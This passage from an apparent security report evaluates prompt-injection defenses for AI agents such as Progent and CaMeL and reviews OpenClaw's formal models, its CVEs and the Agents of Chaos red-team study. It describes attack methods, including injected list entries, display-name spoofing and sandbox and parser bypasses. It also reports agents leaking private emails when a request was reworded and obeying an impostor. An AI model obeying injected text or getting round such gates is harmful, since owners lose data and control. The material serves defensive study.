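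| Simulated service | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Office chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut attack success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. This agrees with earlier results from Progent's designers, who used a stronger model and reported success rates between about 0.5% and 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks.

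This is still weak evidence of security. Narisetty and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight user tasks per service, using a single handwritten attack template that they did not optimize by computer. They suspect that the polite wording aimed at the rule-writing model made the agent itself less likely to obey, in which case the 2.6% partly reflects a poor attack. The email and calendar tasks add nothing to the comparison because the agent ignored those injections even without Progent. The researchers are candid about these limits, but their employer, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

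With protection, the agent also completed fewer user tasks under the standard attack (27.1%, down from 45.2%) and made about fifteen times as many language model calls per task.

#### Stronger tests of Progent and CaMeL

Ma and colleagues built an attacker that uses a frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to diagnose why earlier injections failed and to write better ones, in six rounds for each target. It receives only a count of successes, with no information about which defense is in place. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attacker succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defense and in 7.7% with Progent. The best of four earlier adaptive methods reached 5.1% against Progent with the same budget.

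That comparison is more persuasive than the June test because the same attacker succeeded against other defenses. It raised the success rate from 12.6% to 33.4% against the filter DataFilter and from zero to 28.0% against PIGuard. Five defenses had kept the standard attack's success rate near zero on this model, and the optimized attack did better against all of them except Progent.

How a user words a request also affects the risk. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" leaves nothing open, "pay this bill" leaves the amount and recipient to the bill, and "do everything on my to-do list" leaves even the choice of action to whoever can edit the list. On the most open tasks, the optimized attack got past the three strongest filters in 46% to 54% of cases. An injected entry on a to-do list can look like any other entry,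 so a filter has little to detect.

Progent stayed at or below 11% on every type of task, but on many of the most open-ended tasks it permits only tools that read data. Those rules prevent an agent from carrying out an attacker's entry on the list, along with most of the owner's entries.

CaMeL goes further than Progent by separating the agent into parts. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that one model plans the task and another, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against the policy. A malicious email can therefore change a value, such as an account number, but cannot add a step to the plan.

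In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. *The Devil is in the Context* reports a similar trade-off on newly generated cases, which nobody had refined against CaMeL. Attack success fell from 17.5% without a defense to 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a model to screen incoming text, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All of that study's published rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a set of 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% may be a single successful attack.

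CaMeL's own designers found ways to leak information without a forbidden tool call. For instance, an attacker may learn something about private data by seeing whether the agent's program stops with an error. A benchmark that counts only hijacked actions would miss this kind of leak.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system with a proven limit on the actions that untrusted text can trigger, and tests it with four automated attackers, including one with inside knowledge of the design. None of them authorized an action. Each attacker made only 30 attempts, so the test alone would be fairly weak evidence that the system is secure. The proof is the main evidence, and the attacks are a useful check that the running program behaves as the proof assumes.

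Deterministic gates have done clearly better than filters in tests so far. But neither Ma and colleagues nor *The Devil is in the Context* tested Progent or CaMeL against an optimizing attacker with full knowledge of their rules. That kind of attacker defeated most of the twelve earlier defenses.

### A protocol for testing gates

Narisetty and colleagues propose a common protocol for such tests. The attacker knows the policy and the design, and uses four methods:

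- optimizing the wording of injections against the gate that is actually running;
- falsifying the apparent source of data, where an attacker can influence the labels;
- persuading the owner to approve a harmful action;
- looking for side channels, through which information leaks without a forbidden action.

The tester measures how often the attacker causes a harmful action, how many legitimate tasks still succeed, how often the gate asks the owner for approval, and how much time and computing the gate adds. The tester counts approval requests because a gate could otherwise get a perfect score by referring everything to the owner.

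The June test of Progent carried out only a small part of this protocol. It did not optimize the wording, target the owner or look for side channels. The protocol also doesn't set the number of attempts, so one laboratory could make ten and another ten thousand, and they could get very different results. It doesn't require human attackers either, although people found attacks that the automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* missed.

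### Who should attack, and with what?

Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers first attack their own defense by hand, because they are often best placed to find its weaknesses. This can work well if the developer is honest about the result. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested a detector from his own open-source project, prompt-shield. The detector caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none of 20 from an attacker who knew how it worked.

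He also broke a second detector in the same way, then ran those attacks through his full set of detectors, which caught all 20. He presents this as partial support for combining detectors, but the support is weak because the attacks were designed to beat only one detector. When Nasr and colleagues attacked combinations directly, they got past them.

Developers have an interest in stopping early, so outsiders should attack as well. Nasr and colleagues suggest publishing the code, making the defense easy to query, and giving human testers its full details. Withholding the design may slow an attacker down, but the results for MELON suggest that this can offer little protection. The search attacker succeeded in 76% of cases without knowing about MELON and in 95% with full knowledge. A test whose attacker doesn't know the defense, like the one in *AutoDojo*, still shows what someone can do just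 by posting text online and watching for results. Its success rates are best read as a minimum.

Nasr and colleagues consider a defense insecure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours, whatever the attack costs. That is the right standard for a claim that a gate cannot be bypassed. An owner with little to steal might reasonably accept a defense that costs thousands of dollars to break, but then the report should state that cost. Testers should also publish the attack success rate by number of attempts, because a single percentage doesn't show whether the rate was still rising when they stopped.

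### When a failed attack counts as evidence

A failed attack is better evidence that a defense is strong if the same attack usually breaks weak ones. Suppose an attack breaks nine in ten weak defenses and never breaks a strong one. If it fails, the odds that the defense is strong rise by a factor of ten, because only one in ten weak defenses would have survived. If the attack breaks only one in ten weak defenses, its failure raises the odds by about 11% (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11).

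Testers can estimate this by running the same attack without the defense and against other defenses. Ma and colleagues did both, which makes Progent's 7.7% informative. In the June study, Narisetty and colleagues did neither with the handwritten template. They ran only the standard attack on the unprotected agent, so nobody can tell whether the template would have worked even without a defense.

For a deterministic gate, a tester can remove much of this doubt by assuming that the attacker already controls the model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) includes this "compromised-model" attacker and varies how complete the policy is. Since the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model, a low success rate can't be due to clumsy wording or an agent that refused. Moon and Varshney's proof also assumes a compromised model. The test takes little compute, because a program can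 send millions of tool calls straight to the gate without running a language model.

Testing with adaptive attackers still requires a sensible definition of success. Narisetty and colleagues say their next experiment will cover attacks that use only permitted actions. A tester who counts only forbidden calls would miss these attacks, so the test also has to check what harm the permitted actions did.

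## What happened when OpenClaw had both formal models and mass public attack?

Nearly all the attacks described so far took place in tests, but OpenClaw, the personal assistant whose sudden popularity led Provos to begin IronCurtain, has faced public attack since its first months. Its developers had also published formal models of its main security rules, so evidence from the models and from the attacks can be compared on the same software.

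Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, as a weekend project in November 2025. By August 26, 2026, it had about 388,000 stars, which users give to projects they like, and more than 80,000 recorded code changes, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

OpenClaw is an agent framework with built-in security checks rather than separate middleware. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes its central program, the gateway, which runs on the owner's computer and connects to services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. When a message arrives, the gateway collects the chat history and the permitted tools and calls a language model. The default agent can run programs on the computer, so OpenClaw has several checks. A program that connects to the gateway may need a token or password,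 and a stranger who messages the agent may have to wait until the owner approves a pairing request. Owners can also limit commands to an allowlist, require approval for each command and run tools in a sandbox.

### The TLA+ models

TLA+ is a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them, and TLC is its model checker. The dated lines of OpenClaw's *Formal Verification (Security Models)* (2026) show that the project began documenting its models on January 26, 2026, and added models of simultaneous events the next day. The main claims are:

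- If the gateway is reachable from outside the computer, a token or password keeps out unauthenticated attackers.
- A command runs on a connected device only if it is on an allowlist and, where the owner requires it, has a live approval that nobody can reuse.
- Pairing requests expire, and the number waiting never exceeds a limit.
- In group chats where people must mention the agent by name, an unauthorized person cannot get around that rule with a control command.
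- Direct messages from different people stay in separate sessions unless the owner has linked or configured them otherwise.

The limit on pairing requests shows what a model checker can do. Suppose the limit is three, and two requests are waiting when A and B arrive together. The program handles each request in two steps: it checks that there is room, then adds the request to the list. If it checks for both A and B before adding either, both checks find room and the list ends up with four requests. The four steps can happen in six orders, and four of those orders break the limit. An ordinary test might rarely hit one of them, because the gap between a check and the following addition is tiny, but TLC tries all six. If the program keeps the list locked from each check through the addition that follows, the limit always holds.

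OpenClaw's developers modeled both versions. The locked one has to pass, and the unlocked one, which they call a negative model, has to fail. The documentation lists 18 checks that should pass and 17 negative models that should fail. The negative models guard against checks that pass because they examine nothing, as happened with the empty field in Moon and Varshney's work. If TLC finds the planted bug, the check can detect that bug, but it may still miss bugs that nobody planted.

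The current version of OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* acknowledges that the models are not the full program and may drift away from it. A pass holds only for the states that TLC explores, and some claims assume that the owner has configured everything correctly. The models are also not linked to OpenClaw's continuous integration, the system that reruns checks whenever the code changes. The models' repository once had a partial remedy. In January, vignesh07 described in *clawdbot-formal-models* a script that copied the names of tools and tool groups from OpenClaw's code into the models. A planned job would have rerun the script on the latest code and failed if anything had changed.

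The models are no longer publicly available. In May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation gave the commands for downloading them, but by July OpenClaw was warning that GitHub returned "Repository not found". In the current version of the documentation, OpenClaw refers to the models in the past tense and tells readers to ask the maintainers for a verified location. Unless the maintainers supply a copy, outsiders cannot rerun the checks, and deployers have only a description of the models.

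One claim has also changed. According to the July documentation, OpenClaw isolates direct messages by default. According to the current version, all of an owner's direct messages share a single session by default, and owners whose agents receive messages from several people should choose a setting that separates them. Either the product changed or the earlier claim was wrong. The relevant checks have the same names as before, so a reader can't tell whether anyone updated or reran the models.

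### 1,309 reports in 111 days

Steinberger gave the project's figures in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on the OpenClaw site. From January 10 to April 30, 2026, GitHub recorded 1,309 security advisories for OpenClaw, or nearly 12 a day. The last column of the table is calculated from his other figures.

| | All reports | Marked critical | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,309 | 109 | 1,200 |
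| Published | 535 | 14 | 521 |
| Closed as invalid | 746 | 95 | 651 |
| Share closed as invalid | 57% | 87% | 54% |

Steinberger concludes that the closer a report is to "critical", the more likely it is to be nonsense. The figures fit that, but the maintainers decide which reports are valid, and GitHub shows each report's current rating. If the maintainers downgraded some genuine flaws from critical before publishing them, the invalid share of critical reports would look higher than it was.

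His examples of invalid reports include the complaint that an agent can run commands, which is what OpenClaw is for, and the discovery that someone who already has the owner's token can do harm with it. To deal with such reports, the maintainers wrote down whom OpenClaw trusts and what behavior they expect. A report describes a flaw only if the software was supposed to prevent what happened, so this document serves the same purpose as the specification in a proof. Like a specification, it can be wrong, and a report that the maintainers close as expected behavior may still describe something that would surprise an owner who hasn't read the document.

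Other open-source projects have the same problem. Steinberger recounts that in January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, ended their bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws. They had received a flood of reports that sounded technical and cited real functions but contained nothing exploitable. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, called it "death by a thousand slops". Ending payments may help OpenClaw less, since Steinberger thinks people report flaws in such a closely watched project mainly to advance their careers.

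A deployer can't conclude much from the total of 1,309. The 535 published advisories are better evidence that many people examined the code and found real problems, although they range from command execution to trivial leaks. Steinberger says the number of new reports has dropped significantly and credits the project's hardening, but reports would also drop if people lost interest.

### Flaws that the models missed

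CVE-2026-25253, probably the best-known flaw, let an attacker run commands on an owner's computer after a single click. SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* (2026) reports that OpenClaw released a fix on January 29, three days before the security firm Depthfirst disclosed the flaw. Depthfirst and another firm, Snyk, soon found the fix was incomplete because an attacker could still get around the Docker sandbox. Version 2026.1.30 fixed the sandbox bypass.

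*Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists CVE-2026-25253 as a flaw in a URL parameter that sets the gateway's address. The closest claim in the formal models is that a token or password keeps out unauthenticated attackers. But a malicious link works through the browser of an owner who already has access, so the claim can hold while the attack succeeds. GitLab's advisory database describes a related flaw, in which OpenClaw accepted requests from any website open in the owner's browser. Closing the gateway to outside connections doesn't prevent this, because the browser runs on the same computer.

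Another flaw affected how OpenClaw runs commands on connected devices, which it calls its highest-risk capability. Each request contained the command in two forms, a line of text and a list of arguments. The gate could check one form while the device ran the other, so an attacker could pass the check with a permitted command and run a different one. A formal model covered this path, but the real program broke the rule that the model satisfied, probably because the model represented the command only once. Nobody can confirm that explanation without the models.

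GitLab's list includes several variations on this mistake. On Windows, the gate ignored the special meaning of characters such as "&", which can add a second command to an approved one. On a Mac, a confirmation window showed the owner only the first 240 characters of a message, but clicking "Run" executed the whole message, so an attacker could fill the visible part with harmless text and blank space.

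The modeled claim about approvals requires an approval and prevents its reuse, but doesn't cover who may grant it. A device with permission to send messages but not to grant approvals could approve a waiting command by sending "/approve" in a chat. OpenClaw restricted direct requests to the approval function, but the chat command reached that function through an internal program with full rights. A model checker is well suited to finding this kind of flaw, but the developers would have had to model the chat route and each device's permissions, and specify that only authorized devices may approve.

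On Slack, if an owner accepted direct messages from everyone, anyone who sent one could run privileged commands. The claim about control commands did not apply because it covers only group chats.

The models may still have prevented some bugs. Of the 18 checks that should pass, eight concern simultaneous pairing requests, repeated events and event tracking. None of the more than sixty advisories in GitLab's list describes an overfull pairing list or an event that OpenClaw processed twice. This is weak evidence, because an attacker gains little from a longer list and may never have tried. Most of the reported flaws involve command and path parsing or sender identity, and the models left out most of those details.

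Developers can turn flaws like these into new negative models, so that a later design with the same mistake would fail a check. OpenClaw calls its models a regression suite, which normally means tests that stop old bugs from coming back. But the current documentation lists the same 35 checks as in January, so no flaw published since then has led to a new documented check.

### Claw Chain and OpenShell

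On May 15, 2026, the data security company Cyera published four more flaws under the name Claw Chain. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) gives each a severity score out of 10.

| Flaw | Score | What it allowed | Did a modeled claim cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | 9.6 | Redirecting a write to a place outside the sandbox after the check | No claim concerns files |
| CVE-2026-44113 | 7.7 | Replacing a checked path with a symbolic link and reading files outside the sandbox | No claim concerns files |
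| CVE-2026-44115 | 8.8 | Reading passwords and keys with a command that looked safe when checked | Only in part: a claim requires an allowlist but does not cover how the shell interprets a command |
| CVE-2026-44118 | 7.8 | Gaining the owner's rights by setting a flag called senderIsOwner | No: the gateway claim concerns attackers without a token, and this attacker has one |

Both file flaws allow the timing attack from the /workspace example. OpenClaw's developers had modeled the gap between a check and the next step for pairing requests, but not for files.

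CVE-2026-44115 relied on a block of text inside a command. Unless the command's author marks such a block as literal, the shell replaces variable names in it with their values, so a command that appears to print harmless text can print an access key. As in the Windows flaw, the gate interpreted the command differently from the program that ran it.

An attacker first had to get code running inside the sandbox, for example with a malicious plugin or a prompt injection. The attacker could then steal keys, gain the owner's rights and plant a backdoor outside the sandbox. Cyera sells protection against such attacks, but OpenClaw accepted and fixed all four flaws. The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* lists 2026.4.22 as the fixed version.

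Cyera places the write flaw "in the OpenShell sandbox". OpenShell is NVIDIA's open-source runtime, which puts agents in a sandbox and enforces rules on them from outside their process. The Next Web's *Nvidia turns OpenClaw into an enterprise platform with NemoClaw* explains that NVIDIA announced it together with NemoClaw, a package that adds OpenShell to OpenClaw with one command. Cyera names OpenClaw as the affected product, and an OpenClaw release fixed the flaws, so the errors seem to have been in OpenClaw's code for using OpenShell, not in NVIDIA's runtime. This connecting code corresponds to the shim layer where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs. A deployer who adds a sandbox from another company should test this code as well.

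### Agents of Chaos

The most widely reported attack on OpenClaw agents was an academic study, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). In February, 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents, each with its own virtual machine. They communicated with the agents through email and the chat service Discord.

On the study's website, Shapira and colleagues list ten vulnerabilities and six cases in which agents behaved safely. One agent refused to "share" emails that contained a Social Security number and bank details, but sent them when asked to "forward" them. Another agent let a researcher overwrite its instructions and reassign administrator access after the researcher changed their Discord display name to the owner's. The same agent rejected more than 14 prompt injections.

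Steinberger objects that the researchers gave the agents administrator rights, disabled their guardrails and did not sandbox them, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. He acknowledges that the researchers later added a note about the guardrails to the paper, but says the headlines never reflected it. He also argues that OpenClaw is built for one trusted person per agent, so anyone who shares an agent with strangers gives them access to its tools.

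In the revised version of *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues concede much of this. They say that the agents had unrestricted command-line access, in some cases with administrator rights, and that this differed from the default settings. They also say they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, and they call their setup "homebrewed". But they did keep each agent on an isolated machine, so the complaint about sandboxing can apply only to OpenClaw's own sandbox. They add that they wanted to show that such failures exist, which takes only one example, not to estimate how often they happen. However, the abstract still refers to "realistic deployment settings", which is hard to reconcile with a homebrewed setup.

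Steinberger is right that the study is poor evidence about OpenClaw's gate, because much of it was switched off. The study mainly shows what the models do when little else restrains them. But some failures did not depend on the missing guardrails. The agent that forwarded private emails needed only its mail tool, so a rule about who may receive mail could have stopped it, but a sandbox around the command line would not have. Mistaken identity was also a risk outside the study. GitLab's advisories include a flaw in which OpenClaw's own Telegram allowlist could match a username, which its holder can change, instead of the permanent account number.

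His argument about trusted users has also become harder to defend. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, lets several people share a session with one agent, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. Its new sandbox for untrusted code is off by default. Colleagues who share a session may well trust one another, but owners who keep the default don't get the sandboxing that Steinberger recommends for groups and companies.

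### What the attention gained and what it cost

Outside attention improved OpenClaw in ways the formal models could not have. People tested the real program, including its parsers, plugins and connections to other services, and the maintainers fixed hundreds of flaws. Steinberger says the project also moved functions from the core into plugins, so there is less code to attack. Tests of complete agent tasks now run on every proposed change. Releases used to depend on him alone but now involve a second person and a fixed series of checks.

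The project's fame also attracted help that a small project would be unlikely to get. NVIDIA contributed engineers, and Tencent added full-time maintainers for security and stability. OpenAI provided a tool that finds flaws and proposes fixes. Steinberger works for OpenAI and has an incentive to present the project's progress favorably, but the published fixes support his basic claim that outsiders made OpenClaw safer.

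The maintainers spent much of their time rejecting bad reports. False alarms were also a problem on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for plugins and skills, where the team closed more than 700 moderation issues in one month. About 460 of them were appeals from authors whose work an automated filter had wrongly flagged. Contributors' reputations became less useful too. The maintainers had treated badges for accepted work as a sign of trust, but Vincent Koc, the foundation's chief architect, told GitHub that people copied other contributors' proposed changes to collect the badges.

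Hardening OpenClaw took some features away from ordinary users. Steinberger says the team tightened allowlists and accepted that some things would stop working for people who run OpenClaw on a single computer, although most of the hardening addresses threats that arise only when several people share an agent. The maintainers told GitHub that tighter limits on an agent's workspace brought complaints, while looser ones risked security incidents.

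People who used OpenClaw before the fixes, or who never installed them, suffered the most serious harm. SecurityWeek reported in February that attackers were still exploiting known flaws in old versions. Criminals had also used fake skills on ClawHub to persuade users to install a program that stole their passwords and OpenClaw keys. On January 31, the internet-scanning company Censys counted 21,639 OpenClaw installations exposed to the public internet. In May, Cyera cited about 65,000 from one scanning service and 180,000 from another. The counts are too inconsistent to measure growth, and an exposed installation may be fully patched. But even the lowest count means that thousands of owners had made their agents reachable by strangers while outsiders were still finding basic flaws in OpenClaw.

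## Does software become safer as it ages?

After OpenClaw's first months, a cautious owner might wait to install an agent gate until outsiders have attacked it for a while. This assumes that flaws run out as people find them, and that a few months are enough to find most of them. No agent middleware is old enough to test either assumption, but researchers have tested both on operating systems, browsers and servers.

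### Seven years of OpenBSD

Rescorla's early study, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, suspected that this result came from his data, because the database he used did not reliably record when a flaw had entered the code. They repeated the test on OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long prioritized security.

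The researchers collected the flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and dated each one by hand. They used the day of the public report or the first attempted repair, whichever came first, as a flaw's end date. They read older versions of the source code to find the one that introduced the flaw, and chose the earliest candidate when in doubt.

Of 140 flaws in OpenBSD, 87 (62%) were already in the code when the study began. At least 61% of the lines in the last version were also already there, so the original code probably had most of the flaws because it made up most of the system, not because it was worse. Half of the 87 flaws took at least 2.6 years to be discovered, and the true median is higher if any were still undiscovered in 2005. OpenBSD's developers had completed an extensive audit before the study began, and all 87 flaws had survived it.

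Reports of flaws in the original code fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Ozment and Schechter then fitted seven statistical models to the dates, and the only one that fitted acceptably implied that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws. If that was right, about 42 remained after seven and a half years.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020. The number of known flaws per line kept falling in the system as a whole, but it rose and fell without a clear trend in newly added code. The developers had therefore repaired old code without necessarily learning to write safer new code.

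### How many flaws survive a few months?

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues studied 5,914 published flaws in eleven open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and OpenSSL. Dating so many by hand was impractical, so they estimated each flaw's age from its fix and the project's change history. They checked the method on 1,171 flaws of known origin. A single estimate could be years off, but the errors mostly canceled out in averages.

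The average flaw lasted 1,501 days, or about four years. The lifetimes closely followed an exponential distribution, the same curve that describes radioactive decay. If m is the average lifetime, the share of flaws still undiscovered t days after they entered the code is:

e^(−t/m)

The table applies this formula to the averages for all projects together and for two that differ widely.

| Time since the flaw entered the code | Chromium (average 758 days) | All projects (1,501 days) | OpenSSL (2,602 days) |
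|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 79% | 89% | 93% |
| 1 year | 62% | 78% | 87% |
| 4 years | 15% | 38% | 57% |
| 10 years | 1% | 9% | 25% |

An owner who waited six months would therefore have avoided only about one flaw in nine. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the data include only flaws that somebody eventually found. But these are large programs, and people might search a small gate much faster.

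An exponential distribution is also memoryless, so a flaw's chance of lasting another year is 78% whether it has already lasted one year or five. Alexopoulos and colleagues did not see the rate of discovery slow as flaws got older. It would slow if searchers found the easy flaws early and left only hard ones, as many people expect. Within Linux, Chromium and Firefox, they also found no type of flaw that reliably lasted longer than the others. They concluded that the order of discovery looks random.

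The average age of the flaws that developers fixed also rose, by about 43 days per year. Alexopoulos and colleagues lean toward the explanation that developers are adding flaws about as fast as they remove them. If developers were instead introducing fewer flaws, leaving mostly old ones to find, the mix should have shifted toward old flaws, but the distribution of ages kept its shape and only stretched. However, flawed code was younger on average than code in general, and in Chromium the gap was growing, which suggests that some of the oldest parts have become safer.

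### Fewer reports or fewer flaws?

All these studies count reports, and a fall in reports can mean two different things. Roughly speaking:

reports per month ≈ flaws remaining × chance that a month of searching finds any given flaw

Suppose a program has 200 flaws and a month of searching has a 5% chance of finding each one. People will report about ten that month. Monthly reports will drop to about five if the maintainers fix half the flaws, but they will also drop to about five if half the searchers lose interest, which makes the program no safer.

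Ozment and Schechter acknowledge this problem. Vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill, so nobody could adjust the fall from 58 to 28 for effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla and Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This is consistent with the counts following effort, although a run of new flaws could also bring in more people to fix them.

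A rise in reports is equally ambiguous, since a better search tool produces more of them while making the software safer. In a message to a security mailing list, *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, Christey (2006) suggested also asking how extensively people had audited the program, who they were, and how complex the flaws they still found were. His example was the mail server Sendmail, which had a terrible history, though its recent flaws were intricate and hard to spot. By that standard, OpenClaw's first months look bad more for the simplicity of some flaws, such as a confirmation window that hid part of the command, than for the number of advisories.

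### The quiet months after release

New software often has few reported flaws because nobody knows it well yet. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs. In 62% of releases, the time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable flaw was longer than the time from the first flaw to the second, the opposite of what we would usually expect if the easiest flaws came out first. The researchers called this initial quiet period a honeymoon. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days.

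The effect is moderate. If people found flaws at a constant rate, the wait for the first flaw would be longer than the wait for the second in half of all releases. One flaw can also affect several releases of the same program, so the 700 results are not independent.

The origin of the first flaws is stronger evidence. In 77% of cases, the first flaw reported in a new release had also been present in an earlier one. These flaws had already survived at least one release, so they were not obvious mistakes in new code. Clark and colleagues concluded that early in a release's life, attackers' familiarity with the program matters more than the quality of its code. Attackers who knew the old version could use that knowledge on the new one. The honeymoon was also shorter, relative to the wait for the second flaw, when the first flaw was inherited.

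A new gate with no reported flaws in its first three or four months has therefore done no better than a typical release, so the lack of reports is little evidence of its quality.

### Age counts only for what stays the same

Old code can become dangerous when someone edits the code around it, so years of safe use before the edit do not show that the new version is safe. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes an example from FFmpeg, a library that many video services use. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and records which slice owns each block of pixels, using the number 65,535 to mean that no slice owns it. An attacker can build a frame with so many slices that one of them is numbered 65,535. The decoder then mistakes an empty position for part of that slice and writes outside its own memory. The confusion over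 65,535 dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when a programmer reorganized the code.

Agent middleware can change in this way without anyone editing its code. Suppose a gate has run unchanged for two years with a rule that mail may go only to colleagues. The owner then connects a calendar tool. Calendar invitations can carry text to any address, so an injected instruction can make the agent send payroll figures to an outsider in a meeting description. The gate still enforces the mail rule correctly, but nobody has attacked this combination of rule and tools.

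A new model behind the agent has a similar effect. The old model may have stopped when the gate refused a call, while the new one tries the command line instead. A deterministic engine's record remains valid for the calls it has already checked, but the new model may propose calls that the old one never did.

| Change | What the old record still supports | What nobody has attacked yet |
|---|---|---|
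| A new tool | Decisions about calls to the old tools | The new tool under the old rules, alone and combined with other tools |
| A new model behind the agent | A fixed-rule engine's answers to calls it has already faced | The new model's weaknesses and the calls it makes when tricked or refused |
| A new model inside a detector | The ordinary code around the detector | The detector's judgments |
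| A rewritten parser or engine | The policy, if its meaning is unchanged | The way the new code reads each rule and call |

Security code may need particular caution. Among the OpenBSD versions that Ozment and Schechter studied, version 2.4 had the most reported flaws per line of new code, with 33 per million lines against 8.6 for the original system. That version introduced OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys. Such code attracts more people looking for flaws, so the higher rate doesn't prove that its programmers were careless. Middleware is likely to attract them too.

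### What Claude Mythos Preview found in old code

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic published their account of the model's findings the same day.

The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain one. Separate copies of the model then each took a file, starting with the highest-rated, read the code, ran experiments and reported anything they found. A final copy discarded reports that were wrong or trivial.

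The oldest flaw they found was in network code that OpenBSD's developers added in 1998, so it was present for nearly all of the period Ozment and Schechter studied and for two decades afterward. When some packets go missing, the receiving computer reports which ranges of data have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The code checked the end of each reported range but not the start. Positions in the data are 32-bit numbers that wrap around, as in the Lean runtime and hpke-rs. If the start was about two billion positions away from the real data, two comparisons that should never both succeed did. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new gap to the deleted one and crashed. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it repeatedly.

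The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 1998 flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

These figures measure the cost of finding a flaw, which Ozment and Schechter suggested might be a better measure of security than the rate of reports but had no way to observe. Anyone can now run the same model with the same instructions and budget before and after a round of fixes. If the second search finds far fewer flaws, researchers' loss of interest can't explain the drop.

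### How reliable are the findings?

Carlini and colleagues had contractors review 198 of the model's reports. The contractors agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic's May update on Glasswing reported less favorable results from a larger check of 1,752 findings in open-source projects, all of which the model had rated high or critical. Six outside security firms checked most of them, and Anthropic checked the rest.

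- 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws, so about one in eleven was false.
- 1,094 (62.4%) really were high or critical, so the model had been wrong or had overrated the danger in more than a third of cases.

The maintainers of curl, who had no stake in the model's success, did their own check. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how they received a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and, after several hours' work, accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behavior that curl's documentation already mentioned.

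Five reports are too few to contradict the figure of 90.6%, and curl was an unusually hard target. According to Stenberg, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, perhaps a dozen or more of them for published vulnerabilities. The short list from Mythos Preview is therefore some evidence that flaws run out when the search is intense enough.

Outsiders cannot yet check most of the other findings. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted 1,596 that Anthropic had disclosed to maintainers by May 22, and only 97 of those had a confirmed patch. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. For some of them, it has published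 a cryptographic fingerprint of its report so readers can later confirm that the report existed and has not changed. But a fingerprint can't show that the flaw is real, and Anthropic benefits commercially if people believe its model is powerful. The OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws are better evidence because their details are public.

### Old code and new code after Mythos

Surviving years of human review is weaker evidence that software is safe than it once seemed. Experts had read the OpenBSD code and researchers had fuzzed FFmpeg for years, yet a model found flaws in both for the price of a short consulting job. Owners should give little weight to the argument that a component must be safe because it has been in use since the 1990s.

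Age still had some value. The worst flaw that a thousand runs found in OpenBSD let an attacker crash the machine but not take it over. In FreeBSD, a related system, the same model built an attack that gave a stranger full control through the file-sharing server. Carlini and colleagues don't say how hard they searched FreeBSD, so the comparison is loose, but it fits OpenBSD's reputation for care.

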